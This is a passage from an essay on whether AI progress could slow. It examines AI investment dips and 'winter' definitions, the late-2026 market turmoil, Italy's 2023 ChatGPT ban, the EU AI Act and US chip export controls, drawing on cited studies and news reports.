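Stanford University's AI Index, an annual collection of data about the field, reported that private AI investment fell by about 27 per cent in 2022, to about $92 billion. The next edition reported a further fall of about 7 per cent in 2023, which brought the total fall over the two years to roughly a third. The measure covers money that investors put into private companies and leaves out what Google or Microsoft spent on their own laboratories and computers.

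The 2022–2023 fall in AI funding had mostly outside causes. Interest rates were rising, and venture investors were cutting back on technology startups of every kind. While total AI funding fell, funding for generative AI, which produces text and images, rose about eightfold in 2023 to around $25 billion.

The 2023 fall was not worldwide. Private AI investment rose by about 22 per cent in the United States, but fell by about 44 per cent in China and 14 per cent in the European Union and Britain combined. The slight fall in the global total does not show that investors were moving into the United States, which already had the leading companies.

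Interest in AI soared in the meantime. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and the more capable GPT-4 four months later. Senator counted the papers at a leading AI conference with "large language model" or "LLM" in their titles and found two in 2023, 72 in 2024 and 264 in 2025. By 2024, total corporate investment in AI, a broader measure that includes company takeovers, had passed $252 billion.

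So the dip did not meet two parts of the definition of a winter, since interest did not fall and the money soon came back. This doesn't show that investment has little effect on progress, because developers can train models with money they raised earlier, as OpenAI could after Microsoft invested $1 billion in it in 2019. A fall that outlasted these reserves might have slowed progress.

### Can a number define a winter?

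The simplest numerical test counts any fall of at least 50 per cent in annual worldwide AI investment as a winter. Its advantage is that people can bet on it in advance. The 2022–2023 fall, about a third over two years, was clearly too small to count. The collapse after 1987 was probably large enough, but nobody can be sure because there is an estimate of commercial investment for 1985 and no comparable one for 1990.

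The main objection is that the dot-com crash would probably have passed too, though few would call it an internet winter. The technology-heavy Nasdaq share index had lost almost 80 per cent of its value by 2002, and investment in internet companies collapsed. By 2001 only a small percentage of the optical fibre laid in the United States was in use, according to The Business Times' *The AI frenzy gets a reality check*. Yet internet use grew every year and eventually took up the spare fibre.

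Fast growth before a fall creates another difficulty. If spending has been rising by 40 per cent a year, a fall of half only takes it back to where it was two years earlier. Researchers would have much less money than they had planned for, but would hardly be short of it by historical standards. A single bad year would also pass the test, even if spending recovered in the next.

Another approach is to combine several measures in one index. Anthony (2018) asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus to predict the value of such an index at the end of 2021, in *What will be the value of the (herein described) "AI winter index"*. The community's forecast, from 79 forecasters, was −0.632, fairly close to the result of −0.5. But neither number shows whether money, research or public interest had changed, and a rise in one component of any composite index can hide a fall in another. The question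 also closed just before the dip in private investment, so its result doesn't show how the index would respond to such a dip.

A more useful rule would keep the 50 per cent threshold but require investment to stay below half its peak for at least three years, and interest or use to fall as well. Three years is arbitrary, but it would exclude a brief market panic.

| Case | Did funding halve? | Did the fall last three years? | Did interest or use fall? |
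|---|---|---|---|
| AI after 1987 | Probably | Probably | Yes |
| The internet after 2000 | Probably | Probably | No |
| AI in 2022–2023 | No, it fell by about a third | No | No, both rose |
| AI in late 2026 | No, it is still rising | – | No |

Under this rule, nobody could confirm a winter until three years after it began. Investors and governments that have to decide before then would need to watch for its causes instead.

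### Investment in late 2026

Share prices and spending have moved in opposite directions this autumn. *Bubble or Boom?* (Sterling, 2026) reports that four American technology companies plan to spend roughly $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, most of it on data centres and chips. The bank UBS has raised its forecast for AI capital spending by all companies to $1 trillion in 2026 and $1.4 trillion in 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *UBS Raises AI Spending Forecast To $1.4 Trillion In 2027*. Its first estimate for 2028 is $1.5 trillion, so even in this optimistic forecast, growth falls from 40 per cent in 2027 to about 7 per cent in 2028.

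Chinese shares fell first. By late October the STAR 50, an index of Chinese technology companies, was about 40 per cent below its midyear peak. Nvidia lost 9 per cent on 5 November, two days after Americans voted against data centres in local ballots (Reuters, *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day*, 2026). By 25 November the main American index of chip shares was more than 43 per cent below its June record (CNA, *AI stock rout deepens, with Anthropic hitting $74*, 2026).

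The recoveries have also been quick. The broad Nasdaq index fell as much as 4.6 per cent in early trading that day but closed only 0.6 per cent lower, as Chauhan reported in *AI stock rout deepens but damage is limited by afternoon bounce*. Anthropic's shares, listed the week before, fell 11 per cent below their offering price. By early December they had reached a record high, and chip shares were climbing again, according to trend's *US-Börsen uneinheitlich*.

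Investing News Network's *AI Market 2026 Year-End Review* (2026) describes this pattern of sharp drops and rebounds throughout the year. In September, AI shares fell worldwide after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development, and chip shares recovered within about a week. Other falls followed good technical news. Memory-chip makers lost value when Google researchers published a way to run AI models with much less memory, and chip shares fell again when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released a cheaper model. Investors marked down suppliers because AI might soon need less hardware, which is close to the opposite of losing faith in the technology.

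### Arguments for and against a crash

Those who expect a crash point to the gap between spending and income. Microsoft and Amazon, the only two of the big four to disclose AI revenue, together earn $60 billion to $70 billion a year from it, according to The Business Times, against about $400 billion of capital spending in 2026. Comparing one year's sales with one year's purchases exaggerates the gap, because the equipment lasts longer than a year. But The Business Times estimates that an AI chip may be profitable to run for only two to five years. Spread over four years, $400 billion is still $100 billion a year, not counting electricity, wages or the next year's purchases.

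Companies increasingly borrow to cover the difference. The largest cloud companies issued about $17 billion of bonds in 2024, $109 billion in 2025 and $194 billion in the first half of 2026. They must pay interest whether or not customers arrive, so trouble could start even if growth only slows. Smaller companies already have difficulty. Bonds issued by CoreWeave, which rents out AI computers, yielded almost 18 per cent in late November, a sign that lenders see a serious risk of default. Even Amazon and Alphabet spent $35 billion and $9 billion more cash, respectively, than they brought in, according to September figures from the brokerage Jefferies, covered in NDTV Profit's *AI Spending Boom Nears Peak?*.

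Another worry is that suppliers may be funding some of the demand themselves. Nvidia has invested $30 billion in OpenAI, which fills data centres with Nvidia's chips. In such a deal the investment returns to the investor as revenue, so outsiders can't easily tell how much of the demand is independent. The Standard's *Has AI's honeymoon ended on Wall Street?* (2026) reports a European Central Bank warning that these links make AI debt harder to assess.

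The opposing case rests on actual sales. Google's cloud revenue grew 103 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2026 and Microsoft's cloud business grew 48 per cent, both faster than in the quarter before. According to Global Rift's *The AI Boom Has a Payback Problem, Not a Demand Problem* (2026), revenue is real and growing fast, and the only question is whether it can grow fast enough. Nicholas Mersch, an analyst quoted by Investing News Network, argues that this boom differs from the dot-com one because customers are using the new capacity. The contrast with the dot-com era's empty fibre is strong, but it doesn't fully answer the worry about circular money, because a startup that spends its investors' cash on computing also uses that capacity.

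UBS also estimates that specialist firms like CoreWeave account for about 8 per cent of AI capital spending, while Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX account for 80 per cent. It therefore expects delayed projects and takeovers among the weaker firms more than a general collapse. If the specialists stopped building altogether, total spending would fall by only about 8 per cent. For the total to halve, those five companies would have to cut their own budgets by more than half, unless every other spender stopped too. Their negative cash flow makes such a cut easier to imagine than it was a year ago, but they also have income from other businesses.

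People also disagree about how to interpret customers' disappointment. A widely cited 2025 study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that 95 per cent of organisations saw no measurable return from AI after six months. In Goldman (2025), *We're not in an 'AI winter'*, the consultant Steve Hall regards failed trials as normal testing before a company commits money. The expert-systems boom supports the pessimists, since customers who could not make the products work stopped buying them. But six months is a short trial, and cloud sales have grown faster since the study came out.

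Ma (2026), in *An AI slowdown that takes some air out of the exuberance*, quotes an optimistic Wall Street veteran who thinks that present constraints on spending could make the boom last longer. That is plausible if the constraints stop companies from building far ahead of demand, but less so if they leave companies paying interest on chips that have no building or power supply, which is also a risk in 2026.

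UBS would cut its forecast if revenue growth at AI laboratories slowed, cloud capacity sat idle or larger models failed to improve. Any of these would suggest a loss of confidence like the one after 1987. UBS would also cut its forecast if better algorithms sharply reduced the need for computing. In that case, investment could fall by half while AI improved faster than ever, and a test based on money alone would wrongly indicate a winter.

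### What a crash would do to capability

A fall in share prices affects progress indirectly, when companies can no longer raise money or when their directors lose confidence and cancel orders. Laboratories that depend on outside investors would be affected sooner than companies with large profits from other businesses. Anthropic would have some protection, because it raised at least $81 billion when it listed its shares in November.

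A drop in spending would take time to affect the amount of compute in use. Suppose the world's AI chips last four years, and companies bought 10, 15, 25 and 50 units of them in the four years before a crash, so 100 units are in use. Purchases then fall by half, to 25 a year, and stay there.

| Year after the crash | Units bought | Units retired | Units in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 10 | 115 |
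| 2 | 25 | 15 | 125 |
| 3 | 25 | 25 | 125 |
| 4 | 25 | 50 | 100 |

Capacity keeps growing for two years because the chips that wear out come from the early years, when companies bought few. By the fourth year, the large purchases made just before the crash are wearing out too, and capacity is back to its starting level. If purchases had stayed at 50 a year, capacity would have reached 200 by the third year. Newer chips do more work for the same money, so real capacity would be higher than in this example. Even so, the length of a crash matters a lot, because a one-year crash would leave a modest gap, while a four-year crash would stop the growth in computing that recent progress has relied on.

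The dot-com comparison is also less comforting because AI chips are short-lived. Investors who bought bankrupt fibre networks cheaply could use them for decades, whereas a failed company's AI chips would be obsolete within a few years. Until then, the surviving laboratories might get cheap computing from those chips and could even use it to advance the frontier.

The essay *another ai winter* argues that future AI cycles should be shorter and stay closer to the long-term trend, because companies get faster and somewhat wiser feedback than universities do. The quick recovery after 2023 fits this view, but that is only one case, and companies had borrowed far less then than they have now. Jefferies calculates that AI investment accounted for about two thirds of American economic growth in the year to September 2026, so a crash could also weaken the customers whose spending the industry would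 need to recover.

A long crash would probably slow frontier research more directly than the one after 1987 did, because training a leading model now takes computing power that only a few organisations can afford. Jelinek and Hinton could make progress in the 1990s with modest resources. Cheaper lines of research might benefit, because companies would compete less for specialists and universities could hire people they cannot afford now. That would reverse the shortage that Roger Schank complained about in 1984.

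## Italy's ban on ChatGPT and the European Union's AI rules

A law starts in one jurisdiction, whereas a funding collapse can reach every developer at once. In spring 2023, a privacy order cut Italians off from ChatGPT for four weeks, but OpenAI kept developing its models in the United States. The European Union's AI Act could have wider effects because it covers 27 countries and binds foreign companies that sell there. Its effects are also harder to judge, because the power to enforce its rules for AI models dates only from August 2026.

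### The Italian order

On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT exposed some users' chat histories and personal information to other users. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. The Garante relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, and objected mainly that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a huge scale to train its models. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the order took effect as soon as OpenAI received it, and the company had 20 days to explain how it was complying.

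A chatbot can't answer people without processing what they type, so OpenAI blocked Italian internet addresses on 31 March. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would "of course defer" to the Italian government, as The Decoder (2023) reported. OpenAI's managers met the authority by video on 5 April. Six days later, in the Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023), it offered to suspend the ban on these conditions:

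| Deadline in 2023 | What OpenAI had to do |
|---|---|
| 30 April | Explain how it uses personal data for training; let people object, and correct or erase false information about them; stop citing its contract with users as the legal ground for training on their data; ask users' ages |
| 15 May | Run an information campaign in the Italian media |
| 31 May | Submit a plan for checking ages properly |
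| 30 September | Start carrying out that plan |

OpenAI restored ChatGPT in Italy on 28 April, as Chan reported in *ChatGPT is back in Italy after OpenAI met regulators’ privacy demands* (2023). None of the regulators' conditions required OpenAI to delete a model, stop training or postpone a release.

The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024, alleging, among other things, that the company had failed to report the March 2023 leak and had trained models without first establishing a legal basis (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). The Rome court annulled the fine on 18 March 2026. PPC Land reports that the court decided the case almost entirely on a procedural point, so the ruling settles little about whether the training was lawful. *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (Cross-Border Data Forum, 2026) describes the fine as the only final action of its kind in Europe.

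### Programmers without ChatGPT

The ban came without warning and applied only in Italy, which made it useful to economists. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) studied more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They took the change in Italian users' activity after the ban and subtracted the change among users in Austria and France over the same days. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that activity in Italy would have changed by the same amount as in the other two countries without the ban.

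In the first two working days after the ban, Italian programmers who listed an employer or other organisation became about half as likely to release a version of their software. The daily likelihood fell by 1.2 percentage points, against an average of 2.4 per cent, but the fall disappeared over the next three working days. Three broader measures of their activity did not change significantly, and nothing changed significantly for programmers who listed no organisation.

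*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) replaced that paper, covering over 36,000 users and adding Spain to the comparison. It found no significant change in overall output, but Italians closed about a third fewer "issues", the bug reports and requests that programmers work through. Users who had opened their accounts in 2017 or later, whom the study classes as less experienced, became slightly more productive. The share of these users with any output on a given day rose by 1.9 percentage points from about 23 per cent, and project owners accepted more of their suggested changes.

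ChatGPT may have slowed beginners down with its mistakes, or simply distracted them. But account age is a rough measure of experience, and the rise in the main output measure is only weakly significant, though the evidence for the improvement in accepted changes is stronger.

*Beyond Code* (2025), another study of the ban, estimates that Italian developers' productivity immediately fell by 8.7 per cent. These results are hard to reconcile fully because the studies count different activities by different people. The ban probably disrupted some programmers for a few days but had little effect on Italian software output as a whole. Kreitmeir and Raschky's later study covers only four working days after the ban, so it can't show what happened over the full four weeks.

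Some Italians also got around the block. Kreitmeir and Raschky found a jump in Google searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which make a computer appear to be in another country, and in use of the anonymity network Tor. Many employers forbid such tools on office machines. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology, stayed available throughout. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that people could also still use Google's chatbot Bard, but other researchers date its European launch to 13 July 2023, so Italians probably had fewer substitutes than the pair assume.

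### Analysts and investors

*Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) examined 177 financial analysts covering 112 Italian companies. Office telephone codes indicated that about a third of the analysts were in Italy. The study compared them with analysts abroad who followed the same company, so that news about the company would affect both groups. During the ban, the likelihood of a forecast from the analysts in Italy fell by 10.9 per cent relative to those abroad. The gap between buying and selling prices for Italian shares also widened, a sign that some traders knew less than others.

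The published version, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), used measures that detect AI-written text and found more direct evidence that Italian analysts used AI less during the ban. The effects were stronger among analysts whose earlier reports had looked more like AI writing. Forecasts also became less accurate.

In the 2023 working paper, Bertomeu and colleagues also matched 228 Italian companies with 228 elsewhere in Europe and found that Italian shares in the industries most exposed to generative AI did about 9 per cent worse during the ban. That seems far too much for a four-week ban. A company worth 15 years of its profits would lose only about 0.5 per cent of its value if it made no profit for four weeks. Investors may have feared lasting restrictions, as Bertomeu and colleagues suggest, since prices did not recover in the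 two months after ChatGPT returned. Some other event could also have hit these shares that month, although the researchers ruled out several candidates. The Italian market as a whole did not move significantly.

Matteo Salvini, Italy's deputy prime minister, had warned that the ban would leave the country behind the rest of Europe. It lasted 28 days, too short for Italy to fall far behind, and Italians came back to the same service as everyone else. The ban's direct effect was a fixed delay in the use of one product in Italy.

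The ban could hardly affect AI development outside Italy. OpenAI had released GPT-4 two weeks before the order. At most, the company lost four weeks of conversations with users in Italy that it might have used for training, a small share of its conversations worldwide. *Theorizing the regulation of generative AI* treats the ban as a flawed effort by regulators who did not understand the technology. The ban would certainly have failed to slow AI, but the Garante wanted privacy notices and opt-outs, and it got them within a month.

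### Who must do what under the AI Act

The AI Act became law on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. The law firm Cooley notes that it applies to companies anywhere in the world that put AI on the EU market. The Act calls developers "providers" and organisations that use AI in their work "deployers". If a bank buys software to assess loan applicants, the software company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. A person who chats with a bot at home is neither a provider nor a deployer.

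| Type of AI | Developers' duties | Users' duties | Starting date |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots | Document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content; for the most advanced models, also assess and reduce large-scale risks | None specific to the model | August 2025, enforceable from August 2026 |
| Chatbots and synthetic content | Tell people they are dealing with a machine; add marks that software can detect | Label deepfakes | August 2026 |
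| High-risk uses, such as hiring, credit and policing | Manage risks, keep technical records, design for human oversight and check compliance before sale | Follow the instructions, assign people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep logs | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | Largely the same | Largely the same | August 2028 |

The large-scale risks include loss of human control, cyberattacks and help with biological weapons, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

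Very little of this restricts research directly. The Act generally exempts research, testing and development done before a system reaches the market. A model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations presumably belongs in the most advanced group, so its developer must notify the Commission and do extra safety work. But the developer doesn't need a permit to train it, and the Act doesn't limit compute.

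### The 2026 Omnibus

In July 2026, days before the first rules for high-risk AI were due to apply, the EU postponed them by adopting the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026). It delayed the rules for listed high-risk uses by 16 months, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products by a year. SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* adds that governments got until August 2027 to set up "sandboxes", where companies can test AI under a regulator's supervision.

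Other parts of the law became stricter. The Omnibus bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, from 2 December 2026. It also gives the Commission's AI Office a larger role in enforcement, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. The National Law Review warns companies against treating the package as a broad pause in regulation.

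Headlines about a delay to the AI Act are easy to misread as signs of an AI slowdown. The EU postponed some of its rules, which did not require AI companies to delay anything. If the high-risk rules were going to slow the adoption of AI in European hospitals or banks, the Omnibus postponed that effect too.

### Enforcement in late 2026

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to inspect general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). These are strong legal powers, but the unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff just before they took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

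The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August. One set of requests covered model safety and security, and its recipients included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data. By late November, the Commission had also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

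A question can lead to a fine or an order later, but it doesn't stop anyone training or selling a model. Civil-society groups have pressed the Commission to go further. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups, told Soares (2026) that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years" (*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The EU also faces pressure in the other direction. After it announced an €890 million fine for Google under a separate competition law, President Trump accused the bloc of robbing American companies and threatened "a very big price".

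### Products that reached Europe late

Companies were already delaying AI products in Europe before any of the AI Act's duties for models applied.

| Product | First release | Release in the EU | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard | March 2023 | July 2023 | 4 months |
| Anthropic's Claude chatbot | July 2023 | May 2024 | 10 months |
| Meta's AI assistant | September 2023 | March 2025 | 18 months |
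| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | 5 months |
| OpenAI's video generator Sora | December 2024 | February 2025 | 3 months |

Meta also withheld some models altogether. In July 2024 it said it would keep its upcoming multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, out of the EU because the regulatory environment was too unpredictable. Its licence for Llama 4, released in April 2025, still barred companies based there from using the multimodal models, although Europeans could use other firms' products that contained them.

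The explanations for these delays vary. Google had to answer questions from the Irish privacy regulator, and a dispute over training on Facebook and Instagram posts held up Meta's assistant. Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. A company that dislikes a law also has a reason to blame it for a delay it might have chosen anyway, for instance because translation or local support was not ready.

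The table also makes delays look more common than they were, because it leaves out products that launched in Europe on the first day, such as GPT-4. Europeans waiting for Bard could use ChatGPT, except in Italy in April 2023, so a late product did not leave them without comparable technology for five or ten months. Even if every new product reached Europe five months late, the delay would stay the same and progress there would not be slower.

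### What happened after the GDPR

The GDPR took effect in May 2018, so researchers have had longer to study it. In *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, Jia, Jin and Wagman (2018) compared venture deals in the EU and the United States before and after that date. Relative to the US figures, the weekly number of EU deals fell by 17.6 per cent and the average amount raised per deal by 39.6 per cent.

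The comparison can overstate Europe's loss if investors moved money from Europe to America. Suppose each region attracts 100 units of investment and the law moves 10 from Europe to America. Europe then has 90 and America has 110, so the study's method would show a gap of 20, although Europe has lost only 10 and the world has lost nothing. The results also cover only the short run, when investors may have been waiting to see how regulators would behave.

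In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) examined 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. They concluded that the GDPR drove out about a third of the available apps and that the number of new apps fell by half in the quarters after it took effect. Many of the apps that left had few users. Janssen and colleagues worry more about the apps that were never launched, because nobody can predict which new app will become popular.

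These results probably apply best to small companies that build products on other people's models, because compliance has a fixed cost. If lawyers and paperwork cost €200,000, they consume a fifth of a startup's €1 million budget, but only 0.02 per cent of a €1 billion one. A frontier laboratory can easily pay that, and the Act reserves its heaviest duties for the most advanced models. So Europe could lose many AI startups without affecting the pace of the leading models. The laws also differ in scope, since the GDPR covers personal data in almost any app, whereas many ordinary AI products fall outside the Act's high-risk categories.

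Some scholars doubt that regulation slows innovation much. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty and that investment flows towards regulated markets. Much of the research he relies on is about environmental law, where companies could respond to a standard by inventing cleaner products. The benefit of privacy paperwork to a small app developer is less clear. Organisations also abandon AI systems for reasons other than law. Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, identify six kinds of reason, including a lack of money or expertise, technical problems and lost support from managers. An organisation that cites regulation for abandoning a system may therefore have had other reasons too.

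### Why Europe has few frontier models

Stanford's AI Index counted 40 notable AI models from American institutions in 2024, 15 from China and three from Europe. Critics of EU regulation often cite such figures. American companies had led for years when the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, so the Act is unlikely to have caused the gap. The GDPR took effect early enough to have contributed to it.

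A shortage of capital explains Europe's lag in AI better than regulation does. Mario Draghi's 2024 report to the Commission, *The future of European competitiveness*, put the EU's share of the world's venture capital fundraising at 5 per cent, against 52 per cent for the United States. A European laboratory that needs billions for computing can't easily raise the money at home. DeepMind, founded in London when Britain was in the EU, sold itself to Google in 2014, four years before the GDPR took effect.

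Draghi also found that European companies pay two to three times as much for electricity as American ones. The higher price may matter less for AI than it sounds. A chip that draws one kilowatt all year uses 8,760 kilowatt-hours, so paying 10 cents more per kilowatt-hour adds $876 a year, while leading AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each. A long wait for a grid connection could do more damage, because the chips would lose value before anyone could use them.

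The European market is divided by many languages, tax systems and company laws. In *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024), the law professor Anu Bradford argues that this fragmentation, shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws and difficulty attracting foreign talent explain Europe's position better than digital regulation does. Draghi agrees about capital and fragmentation but also criticises the rules, counting around 100 EU laws aimed at technology.

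Britain and Japan have nothing like the AI Act, yet neither produces many frontier models. Britain is the weaker comparison because it kept a version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. But Japan's example makes it doubtful that repealing the AI Act would by itself give Europe a leading laboratory. More plausibly, regulation adds to a disadvantage that Europe would have anyway.

### The Brussels effect and regulatory flight

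Bradford also coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way companies apply EU rules worldwide. The EU is too large a market for most of them to give up, and selling one product everywhere is often cheaper than making a separate European version. The effect is weak where a separate version is cheap to make, as it often is with software.

Italy's order led OpenAI to change ChatGPT in other countries too, though the changes affected privacy settings and not the speed of research. The Garante demanded several of the new tools only for people connecting from Italy. Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy’s Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI went further and gave all European users a form to keep their chats out of training. VelvetMag (2023) quotes the Garante's statement that some of the changes also covered people outside Europe.

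The AI Act could have more effect outside Europe, because developers would rarely train a separate frontier model for Europe. If a developer tests a model for dangerous abilities or tightens security to satisfy the Commission, users everywhere get the tested model. Soares reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta did not sign. But some of these companies already had safety policies, so their signatures don't prove that the EU changed what they do.

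The evidence that regulation drives AI companies out of Europe is weaker. In May 2023 Altman said OpenAI might leave the EU if it could not comply with the coming law, according to a Reuters report cited by Abiri, but within days he said the company had no plans to leave. Draghi's report found that close to 30 per cent of startups founded in Europe between 2008 and 2021 that reached a value of $1 billion had moved their headquarters abroad, mostly to the United States. That is a serious loss, but most went to where the investors and customers were, and the figure doesn't isolate the effect of regulation.

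Moving also offers little protection from these laws. A company that leaves Paris for San Francisco must still obey the AI Act if it sells in France. To avoid the Act, it has to give up its European customers, so companies have more often withheld a product than left altogether. The GDPR even gives foreign companies a reason to open a main office in an EU country, because they then deal mainly with that country's regulator. PPC Land argues that this rewards companies for settling where it suits them. OpenAI, for example, has made Ireland its European base.

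### How much the EU rules could slow AI

Italy's ban was total on paper but affected few people. The AI Act covers most of the leading developers outside China, but compliance takes only a small part of each company's effort. If the affected companies do 80 per cent of the world's frontier work and compliance takes up 1 per cent of that, the world would lose 0.8 per cent of its frontier work. If progress fell in proportion, the Epoch Capabilities Index would rise by about 13.9 points a year instead of 14, a difference far too small to detect.

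A much harsher effect on Europe's own laboratories would be almost as hard to see from outside Europe. They produced about 5 per cent of the notable models in the AI Index's count for the three regions, so halving their output would remove about 2.6 per cent of the total, or less if the researchers moved elsewhere, and might not affect the most advanced models. Within Europe, however, fewer new companies each year could slow progress, much as the shortage of researchers did in Britain after 1973.

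The estimate for the leading developers depends on that 1 per cent, which nobody has measured. The estimate would be much too low if the Commission used its power to keep a leading model off the market. The developer could then either change the model for everyone, which might delay its release worldwide, or sell it everywhere except the EU. On a smaller scale, OpenAI has already done the first with its privacy tools, and Meta has done the second with Llama.

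## American export controls on chips and models

An export control requires a company to get a government licence before it sends certain goods or technology abroad. Since October 2022 the United States has used such controls to limit which AI chips China can buy, and in June 2026 it applied them to two Anthropic models. The usual measure of the chip controls, how far Chinese models trail American ones, is weaker evidence than it seems. The effect of the June order is easier to judge. It barred only foreigners from using the models, but Anthropic withdrew them from everyone for about 18 days.

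### From the fastest chips to rented ones

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes the rules. The American company Nvidia designs most of the chips they cover and has repeatedly made slower versions to stay within the limits.

| Date | Change in the rules | Nvidia chips China could still buy |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licence, normally refused, for chips that combine high speed with fast links to other chips, such as the A100 and H100 | A800 and H800, which have slower links |
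| October 2023 | Slower links no longer exempt a chip | H20, with roughly a seventh of the H100's calculating speed |
| April 2025 | Licence required for the H20 | Only weaker chips |
| Summer 2025 | Government agrees to license the H20 | H20 |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for the H200 | H20 and H200 |
| November 2026 | Licence required to supply data centres that rent large amounts of computing to Chinese companies | H20 and H200, though Nvidia had stopped shipping them |

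In October 2023 BIS restricted more kinds of chip-making machinery and extended those limits from China and Macau to 21 other countries under American arms embargoes, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. Since November 2023 sellers have also needed a licence to supply Chinese-owned companies outside China. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) reports that BIS confirmed this requirement in May 2026.

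President Biden's government went much further in January 2025 with its AI Diffusion Rule, which created worldwide licensing requirements for advanced chips and new controls on the weights of closed AI models, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and whoever has them can run the model. President Trump's government announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

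Trump then loosened the controls on China. In December 2025 he said Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. In January BIS replaced its "presumption of denial" with case-by-case review, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions. Shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half the quantity shipped to American customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips. Nvidia's supplier makes the H200 in Taiwan, so chips bound for China had to enter the United States first, where the government collected a 25 per cent tariff. Buyers also had to stop banned organisations from using the chips remotely, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips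 Destined for China* (2026).

The H200 is two generations behind Rubin, Nvidia's leading family of chips. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that Trump's government never agreed to sales of Blackwell, the generation in between.

Relatively few H200s reached Chinese data centres. Washington approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and several large internet companies each obtained about 10,000 chips, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). About 600,000 more sat in Hong Kong because Beijing withheld approval for large-scale imports. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper family, which includes the H200, to China in the quarter ending 25 October 2026. On 17 November it said it had stopped shipping them and gave no reason.

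If the quarter's $2.4 billion in sales covered all 600,000 chips in Hong Kong, each chip would have sold for only $4,000. That is far too little for an H200, so most of those chips can't be part of the quarter's sales. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, the sales would cover about 80,000 chips.

Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, said China had largely refused to accept H200s even before Nvidia stopped shipping them, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Beijing was therefore at least as responsible as Washington for keeping these chips out of Chinese data centres in 2026, and any computing that China lost as a result was not purely an effect of American controls.

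Chinese companies could also rent banned chips in other countries, and on 16 November 2026 BIS moved to limit this. Sellers now need a licence to supply any data centre, anywhere, that will give Chinese companies more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates this to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, while VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* equates it to about 330 chips of a more advanced type.

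Both figures fit the same limit of 12 million units. The unit multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 does roughly 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which makes 15,840 units, so the limit allows about 760 of them. A Blackwell chip is more than twice as fast, so the limit allows fewer.

Under the new rule, sellers also need licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company that meets reporting requirements. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days to obtain a licence. BIS formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule in the same document.

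### Computing power in the two countries

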